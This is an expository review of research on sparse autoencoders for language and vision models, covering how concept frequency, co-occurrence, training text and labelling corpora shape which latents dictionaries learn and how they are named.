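In each dictionary, a concept had a 50 per cent chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below the figure in the last column. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens, or about 80 in a billion. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

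The researchers tentatively suggest that this pattern follows from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common concept has a frequency of roughly c/n, where c is a constant. If a dictionary with N latents represents the N most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency of roughly c/N, so the cutoff is inversely proportional to the number of latents. This explains why the cutoff falls as the dictionary grows, but not why it is so close to 1/N.

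Rare concepts also require more text. Finding a thousand examples of a concept at the largest dictionary's frequency cutoff would take about 12 billion tokens, and a sample of 5 million activations would probably contain none.

A model can have a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The reconstructed activations can also contain the information about a concept without a dedicated latent, because several broader latents can identify it together. In the researchers' example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would identify New York City.

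The researchers point out an important limitation of the study. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own training data, so a concept that is rare in one is also rare in the other. A missing latent could therefore mean either that the dictionary saw too few examples or that the model learned only a weak representation. Separating these causes would require changing the dictionary's text while keeping the model fixed.

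Word counts work for "beryllium" but would not work for deception or sarcasm, so the cutoff might not apply to abstract concepts. A suitable latent that ranked sixth on the prompt would also have counted as missing.

There is less evidence from vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with them. The proposed explanation is that too few of the photographs show purple underparts for the autoencoder to learn a latent for them, but this is a single case.

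The bird study also found that matching scores for an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger set has more chances of a lucky match. This problem affects any comparison of dictionary sizes. It was less of a risk for Templeton and colleagues, who counted a latent only if its description named the concept.

### Limited space or slow learning

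The dead latents are hard to explain if space is the only constraint. The largest Claude dictionary had about 22 million dead latents, yet it had no latents for about 40 per cent of the boroughs. Using a dead latent to represent a missing borough would lower the loss, so training must have failed to find this improvement.

The number of dead latents is uncertain. A latent that responds only to a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would stay inactive through a 10-million-token sample about 43 per cent of the time, and would then be counted as dead. But this can't explain why some boroughs had no features, because the researchers used prompts that named those boroughs.

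Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, offer an explanation based on the speed of learning. Training adjusts each latent's direction in small steps that reduce the loss, and the average step is proportional to how often the feature appears. For an isolated feature with frequency p, the error in its direction shrinks roughly as

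error after time t = (initial error) × e^(−ηpt)

where η is the learning rate. In the recipe example, the direction for legal language would take 100 times as long as the direction for heat to improve by the same proportion. Adam, the training algorithm behind many standard autoencoders, adjusts step sizes and so narrows the gap. For power-law frequencies, however, the slowest direction still takes at least the square root of the frequency ratio times as long as the fastest, which would be a factor of ten here. These results assume that the coefficients are already known and fixed, whereas real training learns them at the same time.

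If an autoencoder misses rare features because it has too few latents, the researcher needs more latents or different text. If it misses them because it learns them too slowly, longer training or a better algorithm could recover them with the same number of latents. Vafaii and colleagues built a method that approximately divides out the effect of frequency. They tested it with 16,384 latents on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, so a shortage of latents could not explain a missing feature. Their method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than all the standard autoencoders they tried.

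They also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of about 524,000 latents. After roughly 6 million tokens of training, single latents from this dictionary classified text as accurately as those from a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about rare concepts, because the classification tasks were not chosen to test them. The method also changes how the autoencoder selects which latents are active, so faster learning of rare features may explain only part of the gain.

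### Concepts that occur together

What a latent represents depends on how often concepts occur together in the corpus, as well as how often each occurs. Suppose that legal language appears in the recipe corpus only in page footers, and that 20 per cent of footer activations include it. If the dictionary has one latent for the two concepts, by the rule above it would represent only footers, but training produces a different result.

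In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used two artificial features at right angles, f₁ and f₂, and an autoencoder with a single latent. They varied how often f₂ appeared with and without f₁.

| Relationship | f₂ when f₁ is present | f₂ when f₁ is absent | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ |
| f₂ only occurs with f₁ | 20% | never | f₁ plus some f₂ |
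| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂ if the sparsity penalty is weak; f₁ if it is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

They call this mixing feature hedging, and it lowers the loss. In the footer example, f₁ is the direction for footers and f₂ is the direction for legal language. If the latent points exactly along f₁, the squared error is 0 for plain footers and 1 for footers with legal language, which averages 0.20. If it points along f₁ + 0.24f₂, the errors are about 0.05 and 0.55, and the average falls to 0.15. This is the best mixture, and it matches the experiment, where the latent's component along f₂ was about a quarter of its component along f₁. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing in this case.

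The proportions depend on the corpus. If 60 per cent of footer activations included legal language, the same calculation would give f₁ + 0.72f₂. The model's two features would be the same, but the latent a researcher found would point in a noticeably different direction.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the original and enlarged versions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They therefore measured how far the old latents had shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. One new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the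 old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a different problem, called absorption, which can occur even when a dictionary has enough latents for both concepts. With separate latents for footers and legal language, reconstructing a legal footer takes both, each with a coefficient of 1. But if the legal-language latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the legal footer by itself with a coefficient of about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower. The footer latent then stays inactive on exactly those footers that contain legal language, so a researcher would see a latent that appears to detect footers but has unexplained gaps.

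*A is for Absorption* tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries on the first letters of words. A word always starts with the same letter, so a latent for a particular word can easily absorb the feature for its letter. Absorption was more frequent in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces the mixing of concepts that lack their own latents, but increases absorption because it adds specific latents that can absorb general ones.

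Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner group of latents acts as a narrow dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner groups somewhat less weight improved several test scores, though it eliminated neither problem.

The dependence between first letters and words comes from spelling, so it would appear in any corpus, but the link between legal language and footers exists only in the recipes. Adding contracts would break that link, because legal language would then appear without a footer. A legal latent that also included the footer direction would reconstruct those activations badly.

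### Splitting and larger dictionaries

When a dictionary grows, some of the extra latents make finer distinctions within concepts it already covered, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Feature splitting fits the frequency account, since a small improvement on a common concept can be worth more than a large one on a rare concept. The two larger dictionaries also covered new concepts. They had a group of latents for earthquakes, for which the researchers found no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary.

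Splitting might suggest that a model has no definite set of features, only finer and finer divisions that depend on the size of the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue against this. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. It then guarantees that a good dictionary of size m recovers any feature whose frequency satisfies

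p ≥ C × (total frequency of all features beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant. As m grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the feature with rank n falls as 1/n², for instance, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of m. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

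They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries, and more frequent features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, and features common in both datasets were more likely to match. Both results support a role for frequency, although embeddings differ from the token-level activations used in most of the work described so far.

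The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect words beginning with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent was active.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
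| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" activated separate latents instead of the general "a" latent. The direction of each separate latent combined a component for the general "a" feature with one for the specific beginning. The largest dictionary had both a general latent and the specific ones.

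But the main cause was probably the limit on active latents, not dictionary size. The largest dictionary could use 128 active latents per text, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When the researchers raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. A researcher who finds that a general concept has split should therefore try allowing more active latents before concluding that the model has no feature for it.

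The guarantee also requires that, for every pair of features, the text include enough cases in which one occurs without the other. If two features always appear together, a single latent can represent both, and neither a larger dictionary nor more text of the same kind will separate them.

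## What changes when the training text changes

If frequency largely decides which concepts get a latent, a researcher should be able to change which concepts a dictionary represents by changing its training text. Suppose the researcher with the recipes obtains a collection of contracts. She could train a new dictionary on the contracts alone, mix some contracts into the recipes, or continue training her existing dictionary on contracts. She could also keep the existing dictionary unchanged and train a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct. Researchers have tried all four methods, which differ mainly in what the dictionary loses on other text.

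### Web text against chat text

The original example is the 2024 refusal study by Kissane and colleagues. They trained two dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used web text from the Pile, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chat models. They put both corpora in Qwen's chat template, formatting each web passage as a user message, so the web-text dictionary's training data also included turn markers, although less often.

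The table gives the share of the variance that each dictionary explained, with the average number of active latents per token in brackets.

| Training text | Tested on chat | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.16% (57) | 74.15% (71) |
| Web text | 75.42% (75) | 80.81% (63) |

Each dictionary scored about 6 or 7 points lower than the other on the kind of text the other was trained on, even though it used more active latents there, which normally helps reconstruction. The test used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

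A gap of 6 points sounds tolerable, but it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with refusal. For a more specific test, Kissane and colleagues used a direction that earlier work had linked to refusal. They computed it without either dictionary, from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless ones)

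Both averages use only the last token of each instruction. The researchers then ranked each dictionary's latents by how much their average activity differed between the two groups, took the top k, and fitted coefficients so that the weighted sum of their directions came as close to r as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to approximate r better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

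So the web-text dictionary still captured at least some of the refusal direction, but spread it over so many latents that someone inspecting them one at a time would probably miss it. The three top-ranked latents in the chat dictionary responded to template markers at the end of harmful or harmless requests. One of the top three in the web-text dictionary responded mostly to line breaks, often in passages about chemistry.

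Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains requests for help with them, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a latent for such requests. This explanation fits the frequency account. If it is right, a much wider dictionary trained on web text should also learn a clean refusal latent. The researchers proposed that test but did not run it.

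To separate the effect of the text from the effect of chat training, they trained two more dictionaries on the base version of the same model, again one per corpus. The base-model dictionary trained on chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction more accurately than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text. For this purpose, the training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or the chat model. Even a dictionary trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, did so more accurately than the web-text one.

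All of these results come from one small model, one type of autoencoder and a single training run per corpus. Refusal was also not a random choice of target, since one of the researchers had already noticed that a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B needed many latents to express it. That observation extends half of the result to a larger model, but no direct replication on one appears to have come out by October 2026.

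### How much subject text a mixture needs

Replacing the whole corpus is drastic, and a small addition may be enough. Let f be a concept's frequency within the subject text, g its frequency in the rest, and s the share of subject text in the mixture. Then

overall frequency = s × f + (1 − s) × g

If a concept almost never appears outside one source, its frequency in the whole mixture is about the source's share of the mixture multiplied by the concept's frequency in that source. Suppose that a legal concept appears once in 10,000 tokens of contracts, and that a concept must appear once in a million tokens of the mixture to get a latent in the dictionary. The contracts must then make up about 1 per cent of the mixture, since 0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

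The required frequency depends on the size of the dictionary. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, it was roughly one over the number of live latents. Nobody has shown that this holds for much smaller dictionaries, but if it did, the required frequency for 32,768 latents would be about 1 in 33,000, and the contracts would have to make up about 30 per cent of the text. A concept that appears only once in 100,000 tokens of contracts would be too rare even in a corpus made up entirely of contracts.

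The added text also makes everything else rarer. Suppose beryllium appears once in every 500,000 tokens of the general text and never in a contract.

| Share of contracts | Frequency of the legal concept | Frequency of beryllium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 505,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 90% | about 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5 million |

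If the requirement is one in a million, any share between 1 and 50 per cent keeps both concepts. A smaller dictionary narrows the range of acceptable mixtures and may leave none.

The amount of contract text available matters as well as its share of the training text. If contracts make up 1 per cent of a run of 400 million tokens, they account for 4 million tokens and would contain the legal concept about 400 times. A researcher with only 1 million tokens of contracts would have to use each contract four times to reach that share. Repetition makes the concept more frequent, but it also raises the frequency of every company name and stock clause in those contracts by the same factor.

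Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an early trial of mixing synthetic text into the training data. The researchers wanted latents for a hazardous area of biology but found few in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. When they added synthetic text on the subject, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts became noticeably more specific. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

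A follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, tested whether the new latents were useful by training classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the latents' activity. Adding subject text to the dictionary's training mix improved the classifiers on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the added text, so the gain may partly reflect a shared style of writing. In one of the dictionaries, subject text made up 90 per cent of the training mix, which makes everything outside the subject ten times rarer (bottom row of the table above).

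### Training on the subject alone

Some researchers argue for training dictionaries on text from a single domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on only medical text, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of similar size. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance at every level of sparsity. They were trained on 49 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope dictionary.

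O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict each dictionary's reconstruction error from the original activation. If a linear map can predict much of the error, the dictionary has probably missed features that are directions in the activations, which are what it was supposed to find. The map predicted less of the error for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, which fits the idea that the medical dictionaries had picked up linear features that the general ones missed.

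The latents look more medical too. Examples from the medical dictionaries include latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. Examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". But the medical list also contains a latent for negation and one that responds to the fragment "lapse" in "prolapse", and the Gemma Scope list contains one for medical imaging.

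This corpus covers a narrow range of medical text. Of its roughly 194,000 entries, 183,000 are multiple-choice questions in the style of medical entrance exams, and only 450 come from a dataset built on research abstracts. A dictionary trained on it may work very well on exam questions but much worse on a doctor's notes. The dictionary also differs from Gemma Scope in its training recipe and amount of data, as well as its text. Comparing it with a general dictionary trained with the same code on 49 million tokens of web text would isolate the effect of the subject.

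The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires. A smaller reconstruction error doesn't show which concepts are still missing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also showed, for web text, that a dictionary trained on about this much data can reconstruct well without having reproducible latents.

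### Adapting an existing dictionary

Most researchers start with a public dictionary and would rather adapt it than train a new one. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on subject text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for physics in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search OpenWebText, a general web collection, for similar documents until they had 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a Gemma-2B dictionary on those documents.

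Searching for training text by meaning, with embeddings, worked better than searching by shared words. The word-based method did reasonably well on other physics papers but poorly on physics written as instructions and answers. Training on the seed text several times similarly improved results on papers but harmed them on instructions and answers. The dictionary had apparently learned how physics papers are written as well as what they are about. Fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText gave the worst results on physics, so selecting the text did help.

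Muhamed and colleagues then tried a practical task with a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for this reliance and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. The lowest accuracy among the four groups was 76.0 per cent with the original dictionary and 88.5 per cent with the fine-tuned one. Retraining the classifier after the removal narrowed the gap to 89.0 against 89.5 per cent, so a researcher who can retrain the classifier gains little here from the specialised dictionary. The model was also tiny (Pythia-70M), and choosing which latents to remove required labelled examples that would often be unavailable in practice.

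Fine-tuning can also improve reconstruction without revealing any new features. It may shift every existing latent slightly towards the new domain, so that the same passages still activate the same latents. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies image generators, deliberately preserves when each latent activates by freezing the encoder and fine-tuning only the decoder. Existing descriptions should then mostly remain valid, and the method needs only a small set of prompts from the new domain, but no latent can learn to detect a concept that the old encoder ignored.

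A second dictionary avoids altering the first at all. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the general dictionary frozen and compute its error on the subject text:

e = x − x̂

They then train a second, smaller dictionary that receives the activation x but has to reproduce e, the part of x missing from the general dictionary's reconstruction x̂, and add its output to x̂. If the general dictionary captures the formal tone of a contract but misses indemnity, indemnity is still in e, so training strongly pushes the second dictionary to learn it, and pushes it much less to learn formal tone again.

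The researchers tested this method on Qwen-2.5-7B, using a general dictionary trained on educational web pages. They compared the method with fine-tuning the whole dictionary, adding 1,024 new latents and training only those, and transplanting the 1,024 latents that fine-tuning had changed most into the original dictionary. Each method used a billion training tokens per subject. Each table cell gives the share of variance explained on the subject, then on general text.

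| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.571 / 0.719 | 0.455 / 0.719 | 0.693 / 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning everything | 0.837 / 0.448 | 0.829 / 0.517 | 0.850 / 0.515 |
| 1,024 added latents | 0.726 / 0.714 | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.774 / 0.716 |
| Second dictionary of 1,024 latents | 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.725 / 0.719 | 0.774 / 0.719 |
| 1,024 transplanted latents | 0.590 / 0.715 | 0.505 / 0.702 | 0.703 / 0.719 |

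The top row is the closest thing to a test of Kissane and colleagues' comparison on a larger model. A dictionary explained 72 per cent of the variance on general text, but only 57 per cent on chemistry and 46 per cent on Russian. It explained nearly as much on UN debates as on general text, presumably because diplomatic English resembles other formal English on the web.

Fine-tuning the whole dictionary gives by far the best reconstruction on text about the chosen subject, but makes the dictionary much worse on other text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the dictionary explained only 45 per cent of the variance on general text, and the average number of active latents there rose from 50 to 95. Someone who will only study chemistry might accept this.

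Koriagin and colleagues favour the second dictionary, but adding latents works almost as well. The added latents reconstructed chemistry and Russian slightly better, but more latents were active (71 per token on Russian, against 62) and general text was reconstructed slightly worse. The better reason to choose the second dictionary is that its latents resemble the existing ones less, so more of them are likely to be new. For example, the general dictionary's closest matches to its latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were latents for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

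The second dictionary's latents also scored higher on automated interpretability, 0.75 against 0.67 for the general latents. However, the researchers tested the second dictionary's latents on chemistry text and the general latents on web pages, and one may have been harder than the other.

The gain from a second dictionary depends on what the first already covers. When reconstructions replaced the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B on Russian text, the second dictionary cut the model's prediction loss from 4.72 to 2.06. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell only from 2.54 to 2.41, because the first dictionary, from Llama Scope, already reconstructed activations on Russian text fairly well.

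The method also needs a lot of text. With fewer than 100 million tokens of training, the second dictionary could reduce the variance explained on general text by as much as 31 per cent, because its undertrained latents interfered where they were not needed. The interference became negligible after about 200 million tokens. The medical corpus that O'Neill and colleagues assembled contains 50 million tokens, so many subjects may not have enough text to avoid this interference.

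### Splitting and the search for rare concepts

Training a dictionary on a narrower corpus leaves more latents for the corpus's subject, but the subject's rare concepts may still not get any. As in the earlier example of a second latent for heat, a dictionary trained on contracts may learn separate latents for buyers and sellers before it learns one for an obscure legal concept.

Adding more contracts raises the value of all the legal concepts relative to recipes, but it does not change this order, because the share s multiplies the value of both latents. The new latents therefore go to fine divisions of common legal concepts as well as to rare legal concepts. Makelov and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on task-specific and general text, and saw binary features split into many smaller latents with no clear meaning. They also found that a dictionary could miss a concept the model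 was using if the model represented another concept even slightly more strongly.

To change the order, the researcher has to select passages within the subject or alter the loss. Muhamed and colleagues tried the latter with a tilted loss, which replaces the ordinary average by

L̃ = (1/t) log( (1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i in a batch of N. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, the worst examples count for more, and in the limit only the very worst one counts. Take a batch in which 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.09, but the tilted loss with t = 1 is about 5.4, so training now has a strong reason to improve the one bad reconstruction.

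In a small test on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly increased the average error. On physics papers, language models predicted the activity of latents from their descriptions more accurately with the tilted dictionary than with the ordinary fine-tuned one, which was no better than the baseline. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader latents that combine several concepts, so tilting may increase coverage of rare material but reduce precision. A tilted loss also doesn't distinguish rare concepts from corrupted passages, since both can produce large errors.

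None of these methods helps with a concept that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic added biology text because its researchers were already worried about biology, and Muhamed and colleagues needed a seed on physics. They list this dependence as a limitation, since an unrepresentative seed can bias everything the search retrieves. If the model has learned something unexpected, extra text on a different subject makes it slightly harder to find. The researcher also can't use the number of legal latents to measure how much the model knows about law, because she set the frequency of legal text herself.

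### Text that the model writes itself

One response is to train the dictionary on on-policy text, meaning text that the studied model generated itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that text from other sources produces unreliable dictionaries when it contains material that the model never learned to handle. They gave each model only its start-of-text token, let it write freely, and trained a dictionary on the result, usually about 100 million tokens. By contrast, the replies in the chat corpus that Kissane and colleagues used came from various other models.

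Cho and colleagues judged the dictionaries partly by how many latents two training seeds had in common, matching latents one to one and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They first compared training on the models' own text with training on collections of instructions and answers, which they considered foreign to base models. For Pythia-2.8B, the two seeds shared 29 per cent of latents when trained on the model's own text, 13 to 22 per cent on instruction text, and 23 per cent on text written by the smaller Pythia-1.4B. For Pythia-1.4B, two of the three instruction collections did almost exactly as well as its own text, at about 71 per cent.

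The comparison with ordinary web text went the other way. The table shows the share of latents that two seeds had in common.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Using a model's own text never gave higher stability than using the Pile, and it gave higher stability than FineWeb only for GPT-2. Many of the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the safest reading is that a model's own text brought no gain in stability over broad web text.

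The other main measure is the share of "fake features". Cho and colleagues call a latent fake if it is active on more than 10 per cent of randomly generated token sequences, because a real feature should rarely respond to nonsense. Training on the model's own text gave the lowest share in five of seven models, but every share was below 0.6 per cent, so the differences amount to a small number of latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,384 latents, own text produced about 68 fake latents and the Pile about 88. For Llama 3.2 1B, the counts were roughly 5 and 6.

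The definition is also questionable because a model may well represent the fact that its input is gibberish, and a latent for that would be genuine but count as fake. A latent that misrepresents ordinary prose would also be misclassified, as genuine, if it stayed inactive on random tokens. The measure picks out latents that are active very often, which are frequently hard to interpret but not necessarily fake.

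The method does somewhat better on classification. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on reconstructed activations for three tasks and six models, and training on the model's own text gave the best result in 12 of the 18 cases. It came first for all six models on judging whether sentences are grammatical, although for one model the scores were 68.89 and 68.88 per cent. It scored almost 7 points below FineWeb on judging the sentiment of film reviews with Gemma.

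The experiments give some support to the idea that unfamiliar text makes a dictionary less repeatable. They don't show that a model's own text is more faithful than a broad web corpus. They also leave out chat models, where the difference between a model's own replies and other people's text could matter more.

Generated text is still a sample with its own frequencies. Gemma began its passages with only 0.4 per cent of the tokens in its vocabulary, and a model given no prompt will seldom produce a contract. The mixture arithmetic therefore applies to legal language in generated text as it does on the web. The researcher could prompt the model to write contracts, but she would then be choosing the subject again.

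## How the text used for labelling shapes what a feature seems to mean

Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the passages in a corpus where it is most active and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common. The same procedure works for a single neuron, which here means one column of the activation table. A different corpus can lead to a different name for the same latent or neuron in the same model.

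### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. They recorded a vector of 768 numbers at the final layer for each of about 625,000 sentences. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in a collection.

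On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others mean. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone with only one of these collections would have chosen a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

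To find out how common this is, the researchers had two people judge each set of ten sentences. The judges did not know whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or picked at random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both judges saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
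| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns changed with the collection, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The row for random directions is more worrying, because the top sentences for these directions looked as meaningful as a neuron's, even though nobody would expect a random direction to be a feature. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction for anything. Similarly, latents from an untrained model can receive descriptions that score well.

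Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The ten most extreme sentences in some direction are therefore often neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction doesn't represent that subject. The same direction can seem to mean one thing in one collection and something else in another.

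Unusual sentences add to the effect. Among the Quora questions, the most isolated 1 per cent took up 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most isolated 1 or 10 per cent. The judges also contributed, since some found almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

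The study distinguishes three ways in which a model can represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that leads to more sentences with the concept from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that does this only in the region that one kind of text occupies. A local concept has no direction, only a cluster of similar sentences. If "legal language" were a dataset-level concept in the recipe corpus, its direction might track copyright notices among recipes and something unrelated among contracts.

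The researchers used word frequencies to look for such directions. For every neuron, they sorted each collection by the neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. They tested 915 words and word pieces that were common in all four collections. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only about 1.6 per cent had a trend in the same direction in all four, but that is still far more than the 0.1 per cent or less expected if the collections had nothing in common, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. The words most often involved were quotation marks and everyday words like "can", "is" and "was", which a reader of ten top sentences would hardly notice.

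These results may not fully apply to sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so its top ten sentences are only the upper end of a range, whereas a latent is inactive on most text, so any activation is informative. But the corpus can still give a misleading impression of what a latent means, as in the earlier example of the latent for "reserve".

### Two image collections, two sets of labels

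Vision researchers often choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in a collection of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of changing the collection. They labelled the neurons of one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (about 20,000 images) and once with Pascal (about 10,000).

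Network Dissection labels a neuron by comparing the parts of images where the neuron is strongly active with the parts that people marked as, say, "horse". The score is the overlap divided by the combined area (intersection over union), and a score above 0.04 counts as a match.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | ADE20k score | Pascal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
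| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

Of the 123 neurons that matched a concept in both collections, 69 matched very different ones, according to the appendix that lists them all (the main text says 60). Only 7 of the 69 passed the threshold for both of their concepts, so few of these neurons seem to respond to both.

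The low scores suggest another explanation. For neuron 239, the overlap with pool tables was 7 per cent of the combined area, so "pool table" was already a poor description. The method reports the best available label, even when none is good, and the available labels depend on the collection. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. The surroundings also differ. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

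Ramaswamy and colleagues also did the reverse, starting from a concept and looking for its direction in the network. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one linear probe on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared the weights. The probes worked well on their own collections. Their average AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept were, on average, close to perpendicular, with a mean cosine of only about 0.08. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

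This shows that a researcher can't treat the weights from one collection as the network's direction for a concept. The two probes for "rock" may still detect the same thing, because quite different weights can produce similar scores when many columns of the activations rise and fall together. Testing each probe on the other collection would be more informative than comparing their weights.

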